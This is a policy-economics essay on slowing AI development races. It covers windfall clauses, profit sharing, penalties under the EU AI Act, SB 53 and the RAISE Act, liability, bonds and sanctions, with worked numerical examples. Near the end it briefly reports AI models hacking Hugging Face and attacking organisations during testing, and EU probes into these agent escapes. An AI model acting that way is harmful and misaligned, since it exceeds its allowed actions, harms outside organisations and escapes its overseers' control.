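A clause that makes everyone better off could still fail to attract signatures. Bova and colleagues work out the highest donation enmity at which companies would accept a total pledge. Such a pledge makes the race completely safe, so each company can expect 1 − d. It will prefer this to the race without a clause as long as

d ≤ 1 − (expected payoff without the clause).

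In the baseline, the limit is 1 − 0.578, or about 0.42, so a company would sign if it thought where the money would go was less than 42% as bad as a disaster. The next table applies the same formula to races that each differ from the baseline in one respect.

| Race | Risk of disaster without the clause | Limit on donation enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 2 companies, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 22.9% | 0.42 |
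| 3 companies | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| 5 companies | 45.2% | 0.67 |
| Enmity 1 | 41.7% | 0.71 |
| Maximum capability 1 | 41.7% | 0.56 |
| Maximum capability 10 | 4.9% | 0.29 |

The limit rises with the danger because a company has less to lose by giving up its chance of winning. With three companies, the limit already exceeds 0.5, the level of enmity between them. A company in that position would sign even if it liked the beneficiaries less than it liked its rivals, because the clause would replace a dangerous race with a safe one. Bova and colleagues sensibly advise against making a race more dangerous to win signatures, because the talks might fail.

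*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a related pattern when two companies choose how fast to develop AI and no money changes hands. If the danger is low, two companies that are level cannot both keep to a safe pace permanently. If the danger is intermediate, they can, but all-out racing is still an equilibrium, so they may race anyway.

### Why everyone has to sign

The comparison so far is between no clause and one that binds every company. O'Keefe and colleagues' version would bind each company that signed, whether or not others did, and they worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed. The more public-spirited companies would then be less likely to win. They suggest that signatories could pay in shares and offer new investors a prior claim on the profits. They accept that the clause might not be worth pursuing if no design avoided the problem.

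Bova and colleagues' payoffs show the difficulty even without investors. Suppose only one of the two companies in the baseline signs a clause promising to give away half the prize, again with a donation enmity of 0.2. The race becomes somewhat safer, with a risk of 18.5%. But the company that signed expects 0.574, slightly less than the 0.578 it would expect with no clause, while the other gets most of the benefit and expects 0.669. Both would do best if both signed, with each expecting 0.672, but neither wants to sign alone.

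Bova and colleagues base their solution on assurance contracts, which economists devised to fund things that benefit everyone. A contributor's promise takes effect only if enough others make the same promise, much as some crowdfunding sites return the money when a project misses its target. Under Bova and colleagues' rule, the winner owes nothing unless every competitor has signed. A company therefore still expects 0.578 if it signs alone, and it expects the same if it refuses. Its refusal cancels the clause for everyone, so it can no longer benefit from a rival's promise without signing.

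A promise to slow down has a similar weakness when only one laboratory makes it. Gan finds that if one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals only cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would.

Under the all-must-sign rule, a single holdout can cancel the clause for everyone. Someone also has to decide who counts as a competitor, which is easier with two established companies than in a field that includes new start-ups and foreign government laboratories.

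### Before or after the leader is known?

Companies might sign an agreement to share the winner's gains while the race is open, then want to leave once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore compare an early clause, agreed to before anyone knows the companies' capabilities, with a late clause, agreed to after everyone knows them.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a clause it chooses a safety of 0.4 and expects 0.4, while the second company expects 0.2. If s is the leader's safety without a clause, the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe is

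τ = (1 − s) / (1 − ds).

With a donation enmity of 0.2, the share needed is 0.6 / 0.92, or about 65%. Effective enmity then falls to 0.2, which equals the size of the lead. The leader now expects 0.87 and the second company 0.70, so both have good reason to sign. An early clause would have to take 100% to guarantee the same safety, because nobody could know in advance how close the race would be.

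As long as the leader isn't already completely safe, it gains from some late clause whenever

d ≤ 1 / (1 + s).

In this example the limit is 0.71. It falls towards 0.5 as the leader becomes safer, but even 0.5 is above the baseline's early limit of 0.42. In very dangerous races the early limit can be the higher one, although both limits are then high. Bova and colleagues still advise against waiting, because companies may need time to negotiate and safety research should start early.

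They also conclude that companies might want to renegotiate an early clause in the middle of the race but would have no incentive to leave it. That is too strong, because a company leading by 0.5 or more would be completely safe without any clause and would gain nothing by giving money away. This happens in 56% of baseline races. With a pledge of half the prize and a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would rather cancel the clause whenever its lead is more than 0.45, which happens in about 60% of races.

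The clause is least needed for safety in these races. If every leader in them could abandon the clause, the overall risk would rise only from 13.2% to about 13.4%. The beneficiaries would lose much more, because they would receive nothing in most races. An early clause is therefore a more dependable way to make close races safer than to share wealth.

### What the result takes for granted

Bova and colleagues assume the prize can be divided, so that giving away half the profits makes winning half as attractive. They say the prize could also be market share or economic power, but those are harder to hand over than cash. A company that wants the prestige of being first, or control over how others use AI, may care little about the profits.

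The model also assumes that the winner will keep its promise to share. Doubts about payment would weaken the promise's effect, as they did in the opening example, and the calculation does not show that a very powerful company would honour it.

Every competitor must also sign. In the model, they all have the same enmity and the same opinion of the beneficiaries, but real companies would differ. A clause that supported global health might appeal to one company and leave another indifferent, and the second could block an agreement that the first would accept.

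Finally, Bova and colleagues assume that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. This lets them argue that a company should sign however unlikely it thinks the windfall is, because whenever it has to pay, it has also benefited from a safer race. But a company might pass the 1% threshold by selling many ordinary AI products that endanger nobody. It would then owe the money without having gained any safety, so a company that expected to grow rich this way would have a good reason not to sign.

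## When does sharing fail to slow a race, or speed it up?

In Bova and colleagues' model, a windfall clause slows a race because a losing company still places some value on the causes that receive the winner's money. If losers don't care about those causes, the clause is expensive and makes nobody more careful. If the winner can pick causes its rivals hate, the clause makes the race more dangerous.

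### Money that no competitor cares about

The clause doesn't change enmity if companies think that giving the prize to its beneficiaries is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) / (1 − τd), where τ is the pledged share and d is donation enmity. In this case d is 1, so the fraction equals 1. In the baseline race, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, a pledge of half the prize would leave the risk of disaster at 22.9% and halve each company's expected payoff from 0.578 to 0.289.

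The pledge fails because a company that cuts safety risks losing the prize itself. Sharing half the prize halves what the company could gain by rushing, but also what it would lose in a disaster, so cutting safety is as attractive as before.

That changes if rushing has a cost of its own. In the opening example, two laboratories competed for a prize of 100, and a payment of 40 to outsiders did not stop them from rushing. Now suppose rushing also requires spending an extra 25 on chips, whether or not the laboratory wins. The table gives one laboratory's expected value.

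| This laboratory / its rival | No levy | 40% levy on the prize | 40% levy, with the winner's chips deducted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests / tests | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Rushes / tests | 55 | 23 | 31 |
| Tests / rushes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rushes / rushes | 15 | −1 | 3 |

The levy changes a laboratory's better choice from rushing to testing, against either kind of rival, because it shrinks the reward for rushing while the chip bill stays at 25. This happens even though the laboratories don't care about the recipients.

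A government could easily lose this effect, as the last column shows. If the winner can deduct its spending on chips before paying the levy, the levy refunds part of the cost of rushing, and rushing is again better in both cases. Most profit taxes allow such deductions. The windfall clause also applies to profit, so it would partly refund a winner's spending on speed.

In Gan's model, each laboratory also has an ordinary business to lose, so a smaller prize slows the laboratories down even when outsiders get the money. But their pace depends on the prize as a share of everything they have at stake. A flat tax on all AI profits would shrink the prize and the ordinary businesses in the same proportion, so by Gan's formula it would not slow the race at all. To slow it, the levy would have to fall mainly on the winner's exceptional gains. The windfall clause's high threshold helps with this,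 although its designers chose it for other reasons.

### Letting the winner choose the causes

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and to consider the developers' interests, but leave the details for later work. Larks (2023), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO* that the winning company's managers would end up making the decisions.

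Without a profit-sharing clause, a chief executive who owns a tenth of the company gets a tenth of the profits to spend on anything. If the company has pledged half its profits to good causes, the executive's own share falls to a twentieth, but they also direct how the pledged half is spent. An executive with strong political or philanthropic ambitions might well prefer having the pledge, and would then have more reason to win the race.

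The clause could also make losing worse. A defeated executive would watch a rival spend an enormous fortune on causes the executive might oppose. Larks adds that wealthy people in the industry often own shares in their competitors through ordinary funds, so they profit somewhat when a rival wins, and the clause would reduce that profit.

Bova and colleagues' model can show the size of the problem, although they assume that winners and losers have the same opinion of the beneficiaries. Suppose instead that the winner values its donations as highly as its own profits, while its rival's donation enmity is 0.9. With half the prize pledged, the winner still values its success at 1. The loser values it at

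0.5 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.30.

The gap is 0.70, so effective enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The risk of disaster is then 0.7 × (6 − 0.7) / 12, or 30.9%, up from 22.9% without a clause. This and the other cases in the table are new calculations using the baseline race.

| Rule | Winner's donation enmity | Loser's donation enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | – | – | 22.9% |
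| Half pledged, winner chooses | 0 | 0.2 | 16.5% |
| Half pledged, winner chooses | 0 | 0.5 | 22.9% |
| Half pledged, winner chooses | 0 | 0.9 | 30.9% |
| Half pledged, causes fixed in advance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.2% |
| Half pledged, causes fixed in advance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 21.0% |

When the winner chooses where the donations go, the clause makes the race more dangerous if the loser would rather the winner kept the money. In this race, that happens when the loser's donation enmity is above 0.5. Above that level, a larger pledge increases the danger further. If the winner gave away everything and the loser's donation enmity were 0.9, the risk would be about 38%.

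By contrast, donations to causes that everyone dislikes equally still make the race slightly safer, as the last row shows. A company has no reason to win control of the donations if the money will go to the same place whoever wins. Larks therefore recommends that every company commit in advance to the same beneficiaries. The options include equal cash payments to everyone, which would be hard to organise, and payments to the investors in every company building AGI, which would probably break competition law.

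One reader of the post asked whether a company's board could supervise the donations. Larks thought a board would prevent flagrant abuse but would still let the chief executive choose among respectable causes, especially at technology companies whose founders control the votes or have filled the board with friends. Another reader suggested letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve the chief executive's incentives, but pointed out that shareholders who already gave to charity could offset the clause by giving less of their own money.

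The best reply was that, under the original proposal, the money would go into a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company known to have made such a pledge had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a large say in who ran one. That is a good reason to distrust a vague pledge, but a much weaker objection to a clause that names its beneficiaries and trustees before the race is decided, because the winner would then have little left to choose.

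### Prizes that profits cannot replace

Some competitors want to win for reasons that have little to do with profit. Tan describes the prize as lasting strategic dominance, with the loser giving up its military, political and economic independence. Tan recommends a windfall clause, but dominance can't be divided like money. A state that had lost its independence would depend on the winner to keep paying and could not force it to.

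Companies have similar motives. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, a 2025 OpenAI post, chief executive Sam Altman tells employees that the company wants democratic AI to prevail over authoritarian AI. Nobody can give the other side part of that victory, and the prestige of having been first is just as hard to divide.

Bova and colleagues' model gives an estimate of the effect if companies' enmity is the same for profits as for the rest of the prize. If profits make up half of what a company values about winning, a promise to give away half the profits works like a pledge of a quarter of the whole prize. At a donation enmity of 0.2, that promise lowers the risk from 22.9% to 18.4%. Giving away all the profits would lower it to 13.2%, the same as giving away half if the prize were all money.

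A developer may also want to win because it believes its own system would be safer. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium, and an equal division of the profits does not remove it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs the leader 10, and a disaster costs each side 1,000. If both sides' systems have a 90% chance of being safe and they share the prize equally, leading is worth

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −65,

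and following is worth −55, because the follower avoids the cost of deploying. Each side would rather follow. Now suppose one side thinks its rival's system has only an 85% chance of being safe. Following is then worth

0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −107.5,

so that side would rather deploy first, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. With these numbers, a safety advantage of about one percentage point is enough to make leading more attractive. The advantage need not be real, either, since a developer acts on what it believes. Greater fear of disaster strengthens this motive.

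### Does great wealth make sharing easier?

A good argument on the other side is that a person's second trillion dollars probably does much less for them than their first, so a winner could give away a vast sum without missing it much. In Bova and colleagues' terms, someone who already has everything they want to buy might have a very low donation enmity.

Suppose two founders each have $1 billion and compete for a prize of $1,000 billion. Suppose also that each doubling of a founder's wealth is worth the same to them, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion matters as much as going from $500 billion to $1,000 billion. The table compares the prize gap in dollars and in doublings.

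| What happens to the prize | Gap in dollars | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps it all | $1,000 billion | 10.0 |
| 1% goes to the loser | $980 billion | 6.5 |
| 10% goes to the loser | $800 billion | 3.2 |
| 50% goes to outsiders | $500 billion | 9.0 |

On this assumption, giving the loser a tenth of the prize closes about two-thirds of the gap, because it makes the loser a hundred times richer. If extra wealth does matter less as people get richer, sharing could work at rates that looked far too low in the previous section.

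But this depends on paying the loser, as the last row shows. Giving half the prize to outsiders closes only a tenth of the gap, because the winner is still very rich and the loser is no better off. The diminishing value of wealth therefore strengthens the case for compensating rivals much more than the case for a clause that pays good causes. In this example, the clause helps only to the extent that the founders care about those causes for their own sake.

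The assumption is also more plausible for a founder's personal spending than for a company. A shareholder with a small stake in an AI company would value the company's second trillion almost as much as its first. And founders may want money for purposes where more of it remains useful, such as gaining political influence or building the next AI system. Larks's worry about chief executives with political projects is about such people.

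### Companies that stay outside the clause

O'Keefe and colleagues favour a private agreement partly because persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority for a new tax. But investors can go elsewhere, which puts the companies that sign at a disadvantage.

The disadvantage depends on how much of a company's present value comes from the chance of a windfall. If that chance accounts for half its value and the company pledges half of any windfall, its shares lose a quarter of their value, and it has to sell a third more of them to raise the same sum for chips. If its pledge would instead take 9.8% of its profits, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a $5 trillion profit, its shares lose about 5%. So rates low enough to keep investors are too low to slow the race much.

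O'Keefe and colleagues' remedy is to pay the beneficiaries in shares and give new investors a prior claim. Whether it would work depends on the details. If the company merely issues the beneficiaries new shares instead of paying cash, it dilutes everyone's holdings, and investors lose about as much as before. New investors are properly protected only if the clause doesn't apply to their part of the profits.

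That protection weakens the clause. If a young company with 100 shares pledges half its profits and then sells 300 new, exempt shares, the pledge covers only a quarter of the company and takes 12.5% of the profits instead of 50%. At a donation enmity of 0.2, the smaller pledge would reduce the risk in the baseline race only from 22.9% to 20.8%. The company could even buy back the original shares and escape the pledge altogether. Since the leading laboratories raise most of their money after their early years, a generous exemption could leave very little for the clause to distribute.

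OpenAI's history suggests that investors do care about such limits. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) recalls that in 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. It created a company that capped the profits of investors and employees and would pass the rest to a non-profit. Even with this cap, the company soon raised more than $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By the end of 2024, however, rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI said investors at this scale wanted conventional shares.

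Altman gave a different reason for removing the cap in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did in a world with many successful AGI companies. That is reasonable if the concern is fairness, because no single company would then capture all the gains. But it is nearly backwards for safety, because in Bova and colleagues' model more competitors make the race more dangerous, which increases the benefits of a shared limit on profits.

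This is only one case, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want fewer restrictions, but it fits the worry that a company cannot easily limit its investors' profits when its competitors don't. The all-must-sign rule from the previous section would help. A law covering every company would remove the disadvantage at home, though foreign rivals could still offer investors better terms.

### Paying people to enter the race

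Paying the losers directly avoids several of these problems, since a rival certainly values money it receives itself. But while a guaranteed share for losers narrows the gap between the prizes, it also makes entering the race more attractive, because even losers get paid. The level of the prizes likewise affects who enters in Lazear and Rosen's promotion contests.

Suppose a serious attempt to enter the race costs 10 and gives a newcomer a 5% chance of winning a prize of 100. The attempt has an expected value of 5 before costs, so the newcomer stays out. If the winner must instead divide 40 among the losers, and the newcomer would be one of two, the same attempt is worth

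0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 20 = 22.

Entering the race is now profitable. Each new competitor reduces the payment per loser, so entry eventually stops, but with these numbers only when there are six competitors.

More competitors could undo the benefit of sharing. If a payment to losers worked as well as the earlier pledge of half the prize, it would reduce the risk in a two-company race from 22.9% to 13.2%. A third company would raise the risk to 19.0%, and a fourth would raise it to 24.2%, higher than with two companies and no sharing.

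Gan's model also suggests that catastrophe is more likely with more than two laboratories. With two, each uses 11% of its computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four or five, each uses as much as the model allows, and the chance is 81%. These results assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, some may slow down as others arrive, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated. Gan does not consider newcomers who enter to collect a loser's share, and a few weak entrants might frighten the leaders less than an equal rival would.

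Limiting the payment to companies that were serious competitors on a fixed date would prevent opportunistic entry, but it would also give today's leading companies an income that no later rival could earn. Making the payment depend on safety work would be better, because any company, including a newcomer, would have to do something useful to qualify.

A condition of this kind would also help with free-riding. A laboratory that is sure of a comfortable payment may stop trying, which makes everyone safer if it gives up a reckless attempt to catch the leader. But it may instead close its safety research team, and then its rivals also lose discoveries they could have used. If the payment is unconditional, the laboratory receives it in either case.

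Gan also considers what would happen if laboratories shared knowledge instead of money. If all of them had to publish every advance in capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added instead of only a third. In the model, research falls from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, the dangerous period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 6%. Gan warns that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out AI's benefits to everyone else, so it doesn't count the harm of delaying new medicines or cheaper services by more than four years.

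## How do up-front deterrents work, and how large must they be?

A deterrent can restrain even a developer that would take no comfort from a share of its rival's profits. It works when the developer expects to lose more from a violation than it would gain:

q × F > G.

Here q is the chance that an enforcer catches the violation and collects the penalty, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from the violation.

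Suppose skipping some safety tests adds five percentage points to a company's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize. The shortcut is then worth $50 billion. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $100 billion if the enforcer has a 50% chance of catching it, or $1 trillion, the full value of the prize, if the chance is only 5%.

The gain from rushing also depends on what the rival does. In the opening example, where two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, rushing brings 30 more than testing if the rival tests, and 40 more if the rival rushes. But if both rush, each deploys first only half the time, so each risks the penalty only half the time. The table shows what the penalty must exceed.

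| Chance that the enforcer catches a violation | To make mutual care an equilibrium | To make testing better even against a rushing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 160 |
| 25% | 120 | 320 |

A penalty between the two figures in a given row makes mutual care possible but leaves mutual rushing possible too. With a 50% chance of detection, ruling out mutual rushing takes a penalty of 160, which is more than the prize. Few competitors could pay that, least of all one that had just lost the prize in a disaster. A regulator that cannot raise the penalty further can still improve its inspections, since doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the penalty.

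### What the law could charge in December 2026

Three laws set penalties for developers of the most capable models. The table is based on their official texts: the European Commission's *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) of the RAISE Act.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
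| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or obstruction of the Commission's inquiries | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
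| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. The next table applies the maximums to a company with that turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it | Largest gain it deters, at a 50% chance of detection |
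|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $750 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 10 minutes | $500,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Half an hour | $1.5 million |

None of these penalties comes near the $100 billion in the example. The European maximum would deter a shortcut only if the shortcut added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning. California would have to prove 100,000 separate violations to reach that amount. The European cap also depends on the previous year's turnover, which makes it proportionally smaller for a fast-growing company. If turnover triples in a year, the cap is 1% of current turnover.

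Legislators reduced both American penalties before the laws took effect. A California Legislature analysis shows that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York lowered its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. The cuts hardly mattered to a race, because a company that earns $50 billion a year earns even the highest original maximum, $30 million, in about five hours.

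The triggers are a bigger weakness. Neither American law directly forbids the release of a dangerous model. Releasing one is a violation mainly if the developer's own framework ruled it out, and under SB 53 a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that fears a rival can therefore weaken its framework instead of violating it, much as Anthropic did when it gave up its commitment to pause. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

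The American laws do more for detection. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, and it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, allows 72 hours. These rules raise q, but even a high chance of losing $1 million is a small deterrent.

The European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which is a stronger power than the fine. If a company with a $50 billion turnover made a fifth of it in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

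### Liability and what a company can pay

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does, so no official has to decide in advance which tests it should run. Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability with safety regulation. Liability does better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after accidents. Regulation does better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm appears years later or victims cannot trace it. Shavell concludes that the two often work best together.

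Both halves of this argument apply to AI. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, but the damage from the worst accidents would far exceed any developer's assets.

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm, so it is well worth taking for society. But a company with $500 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so the precaution is worth just 0.1% of that to the company, or $500 million. The company will skip it unless it has some other reason to be careful. Only a company with more than $2 trillion in assets would find the precaution worthwhile.

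The limit also removes the incentive to make a disaster smaller. This company would be just as bankrupt after a $1 trillion accident as after a $10 trillion one, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces the damage from the larger amount to the smaller.

In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are sums beyond the victim's loss, after small accidents. These would make developers pay for the uninsurable risk they also took, which is the risk of harm so great that no court could collect compensation for it. Weil would also treat the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

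Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident that reveals the same flaw. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay 10% of that, or $1 billion. This equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the developer has to account for that harm in full when deciding how careful to be, even though nobody will ever sue over the catastrophe.

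The deterrent depends heavily on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. If the accident that revealed the risk were as rare as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $10 trillion, more than the developer could pay. The court must also estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the jury put that chance at 1 in 1,000, the award would rise to $100 billion.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that his version would have to apply without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is a hundred times the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme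 could have done much greater harm.

Other proposals would give lawsuits a smaller role. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that developers certified by government-supervised private bodies should gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This would encourage developers to seek certification but remove some of the legal pressure that Weil wants to increase. The objections to Weil's idea are serious, but using even a crude estimate of catastrophic risk may be better than relying on ordinary liability, under which a company pays nothing for harm beyond its assets.

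### Insurance, bonds and licences

A government could require developers to buy insurance against the harm they might cause. Developers would pay for their risks every year through premiums, and insurers would have a reason to inspect their work. Shavell's 2005 analysis finds that compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they cannot, it may reduce care, because a company that took care to protect its own assets can now leave the loss to its insurer.

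Insurers also cap their payouts. A policy that pays at most $10 billion has an expected payout of $1 million for the 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a thousandth of the expected harm. Insurance of this size could encourage care over ordinary accidents, but its premiums would barely reflect the risk of catastrophe.

With a bond, the enforcer already holds the money, so the developer's ability to pay later doesn't matter. A developer that complies loses only the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. If that is four percentage points a year, a $50 billion bond costs the developer $2 billion a year. A bond of that size is just enough to offset the shortcut in the first example if the inspector never misses a violation. It also equals a full year of OpenAI's revenue. Newcomers could not raise that much, so large bonds would protect established companies from competition.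 Small bonds have worked poorly in oil drilling, where they often don't cover the cost of cleanup. Tan derives a formula for how large the forfeited sum must be in a race.

A licensing requirement bans unapproved development instead of charging for it. This is useful when nobody knows how much the prize is worth to a developer, since the authority needs to judge only whether the system is safe enough, though that may be just as hard. If the authority wrongly refuses a licence, the public loses a useful system, and if it wrongly grants one, the licence provides no further protection.

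The effect of a licence requirement also depends on how it is enforced. If the only consequence of deploying without a licence is a fine, the developer will compare the fine with its gain, as before. The requirement is more effective when the authorities can physically prevent unlicensed deployment, for example by stopping the supply of chips or electricity to a data centre.

The RAISE Act has a rule of this form. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so officials can use it to find whom to call after an accident but not to judge whether the model is safe.

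### Slowing the careless and helping the careful

Penalties and rewards can also affect a developer's speed. In the earlier model of developers who copy one another, care is better for the group when p, the chance that a careless developer suffers a setback, is above 0.33, but it spreads only when p is above 0.78. Han, Pereira and colleagues tested which incentives could make care spread between those two values in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020).

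A penalty on current earnings does not deter careless development in a short race. The model's results stay the same even if careless developers risk detection in every round and lose everything they earned in that round. Those earnings are tiny compared with the prize, so only speed and the risk of a setback matter. A fine of 3% of turnover has the same weakness.

The sanctions that do work slow the offender down. A careful developer that sees a rival cutting corners can reduce the rival's speed from the next round, at some cost to its own. It might report the misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate. Suppose the sanction takes the same amount of speed, k, from both sides, and that careless developers started at speed s. With a large prize and many rounds, the payoffs in the model imply that developers who are careful and impose sanctions spread when p is greater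 than about

1 − 1 / (3s − 2k).

With s at 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 without sanctions to 0.67 when k is 0.75 and 0.33 when k is 1.5. When k is 1.5, neither side can finish, and careful development spreads wherever it is better for the group. A sanction can therefore work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, because it removes the careless developer's chance of an easy win.

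Sanctions do damage when they are unnecessary but slow the rival a lot and the sanctioning developer only a little. If a careful developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1.0 from a careless rival, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the careful developer wins. Careful developers who do this can displace careless ones even when the risk, p, is only 0.1. At that risk, two careless developers would each average 0.675 of the prize per round, compared with 0.5 for two careful ones, so the group loses about a quarter of its gains when careful developers take over.

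A reward makes another careful developer faster, for instance through shared knowledge or staff. If it adds b to the recipient's speed and takes a from the giver's, developers who give rewards spread when p is greater than

1 − (1 + b − a) / (3s).

The reward helps only if b is greater than a. When a is 1.5 and b is 3, the threshold falls to 0.44. Developers who give rewards never become common, because careful developers who accept rewards without giving any do better. But the givers can displace careless developers before losing ground to the careful developers who give nothing, which leaves the population careful.

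This also explains why rewards do not suppress useful risk-taking. They don't slow careless developers, and when the danger is low, careless developers soon displace the careful ones who stopped giving rewards. Sanctions are usually more effective where care is needed, so Han and colleagues recommend them when the danger is known to be high and rewards when it is uncertain.

That advice suits AI less well than it seems. In the model, a setback ruins only the careless developer, so a mistaken sanction leaves the group worse off than a mistaken reward does. If a disaster could hurt everyone, failing to stop a reckless developer might be much worse than a mistaken sanction. Rewards also speed up development, which is a drawback if society needs time to prepare.

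### Punishing broken promises

A regulator could avoid punishing useful risk-taking if developers chose for themselves which rules to accept. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to be careful before they race. The agreement stands only if both accept it. Developers are punished only for cutting corners after accepting, so one that openly refuses can take risks without punishment.

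Developers who offer the agreement are careful only with partners who accept it and cut corners against anyone else, so a developer that refuses gives up the chance to race against a slow, careful rival. At low risk, developers who openly take risks still dominate, as the group would prefer. At intermediate risk, developers who keep the agreement and punish breaches take over. At high risk, most developers are careful without any agreement.

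The arrangement also works when an outside institution imposes the sanctions. If the sanctions are weak, however, it attracts developers who promise to be careful and then cheat. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the reputation of those who cheat. They also argue that their scheme needs less legal machinery than a windfall clause, because ordinary contracts could enforce it. That seems doubtful, because enforcing a safety agreement requires someone who can see what happens inside the laboratory, whereas an accountant can check a company's profits.

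Like this scheme, SB 53 punishes developers that break their own frameworks, but it lacks the part that discourages refusal. A developer with an undemanding framework still races against rivals with stricter ones, and those rivals do not relax their standards in response. The EU's voluntary code of practice also differs from the scheme. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not, but that the AI Act still binds Meta.

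### A visible trigger, a willing enforcer and no refuge

An enforcer can easily see a public release, but dangerous acts may happen before it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December. The AI Act exempts some research, so the case may depend on whether failing to assess risks during internal work violates the Act. When it is this unclear what triggers a penalty, a developer can hope that the rule won't cover its own shortcut.

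The enforcer must also be willing to act. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, less than a month after gaining its powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Researchers and campaigners had urged it to use penalties where appropriate, while President Trump had warned that Europe would pay "a very big price" for fining American companies. Soares quotes an official who preferred to talk about constructive dialogue.

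Developers will take such hesitation into account. Suppose the Commission has a 50% chance of noticing a violation. If it immediately punished every violation it noticed, a $100 billion fine would offset a $50 billion gain. If it punished only half of them, and the fine arrived five years later, the fine would have to be about $322 billion for a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year.

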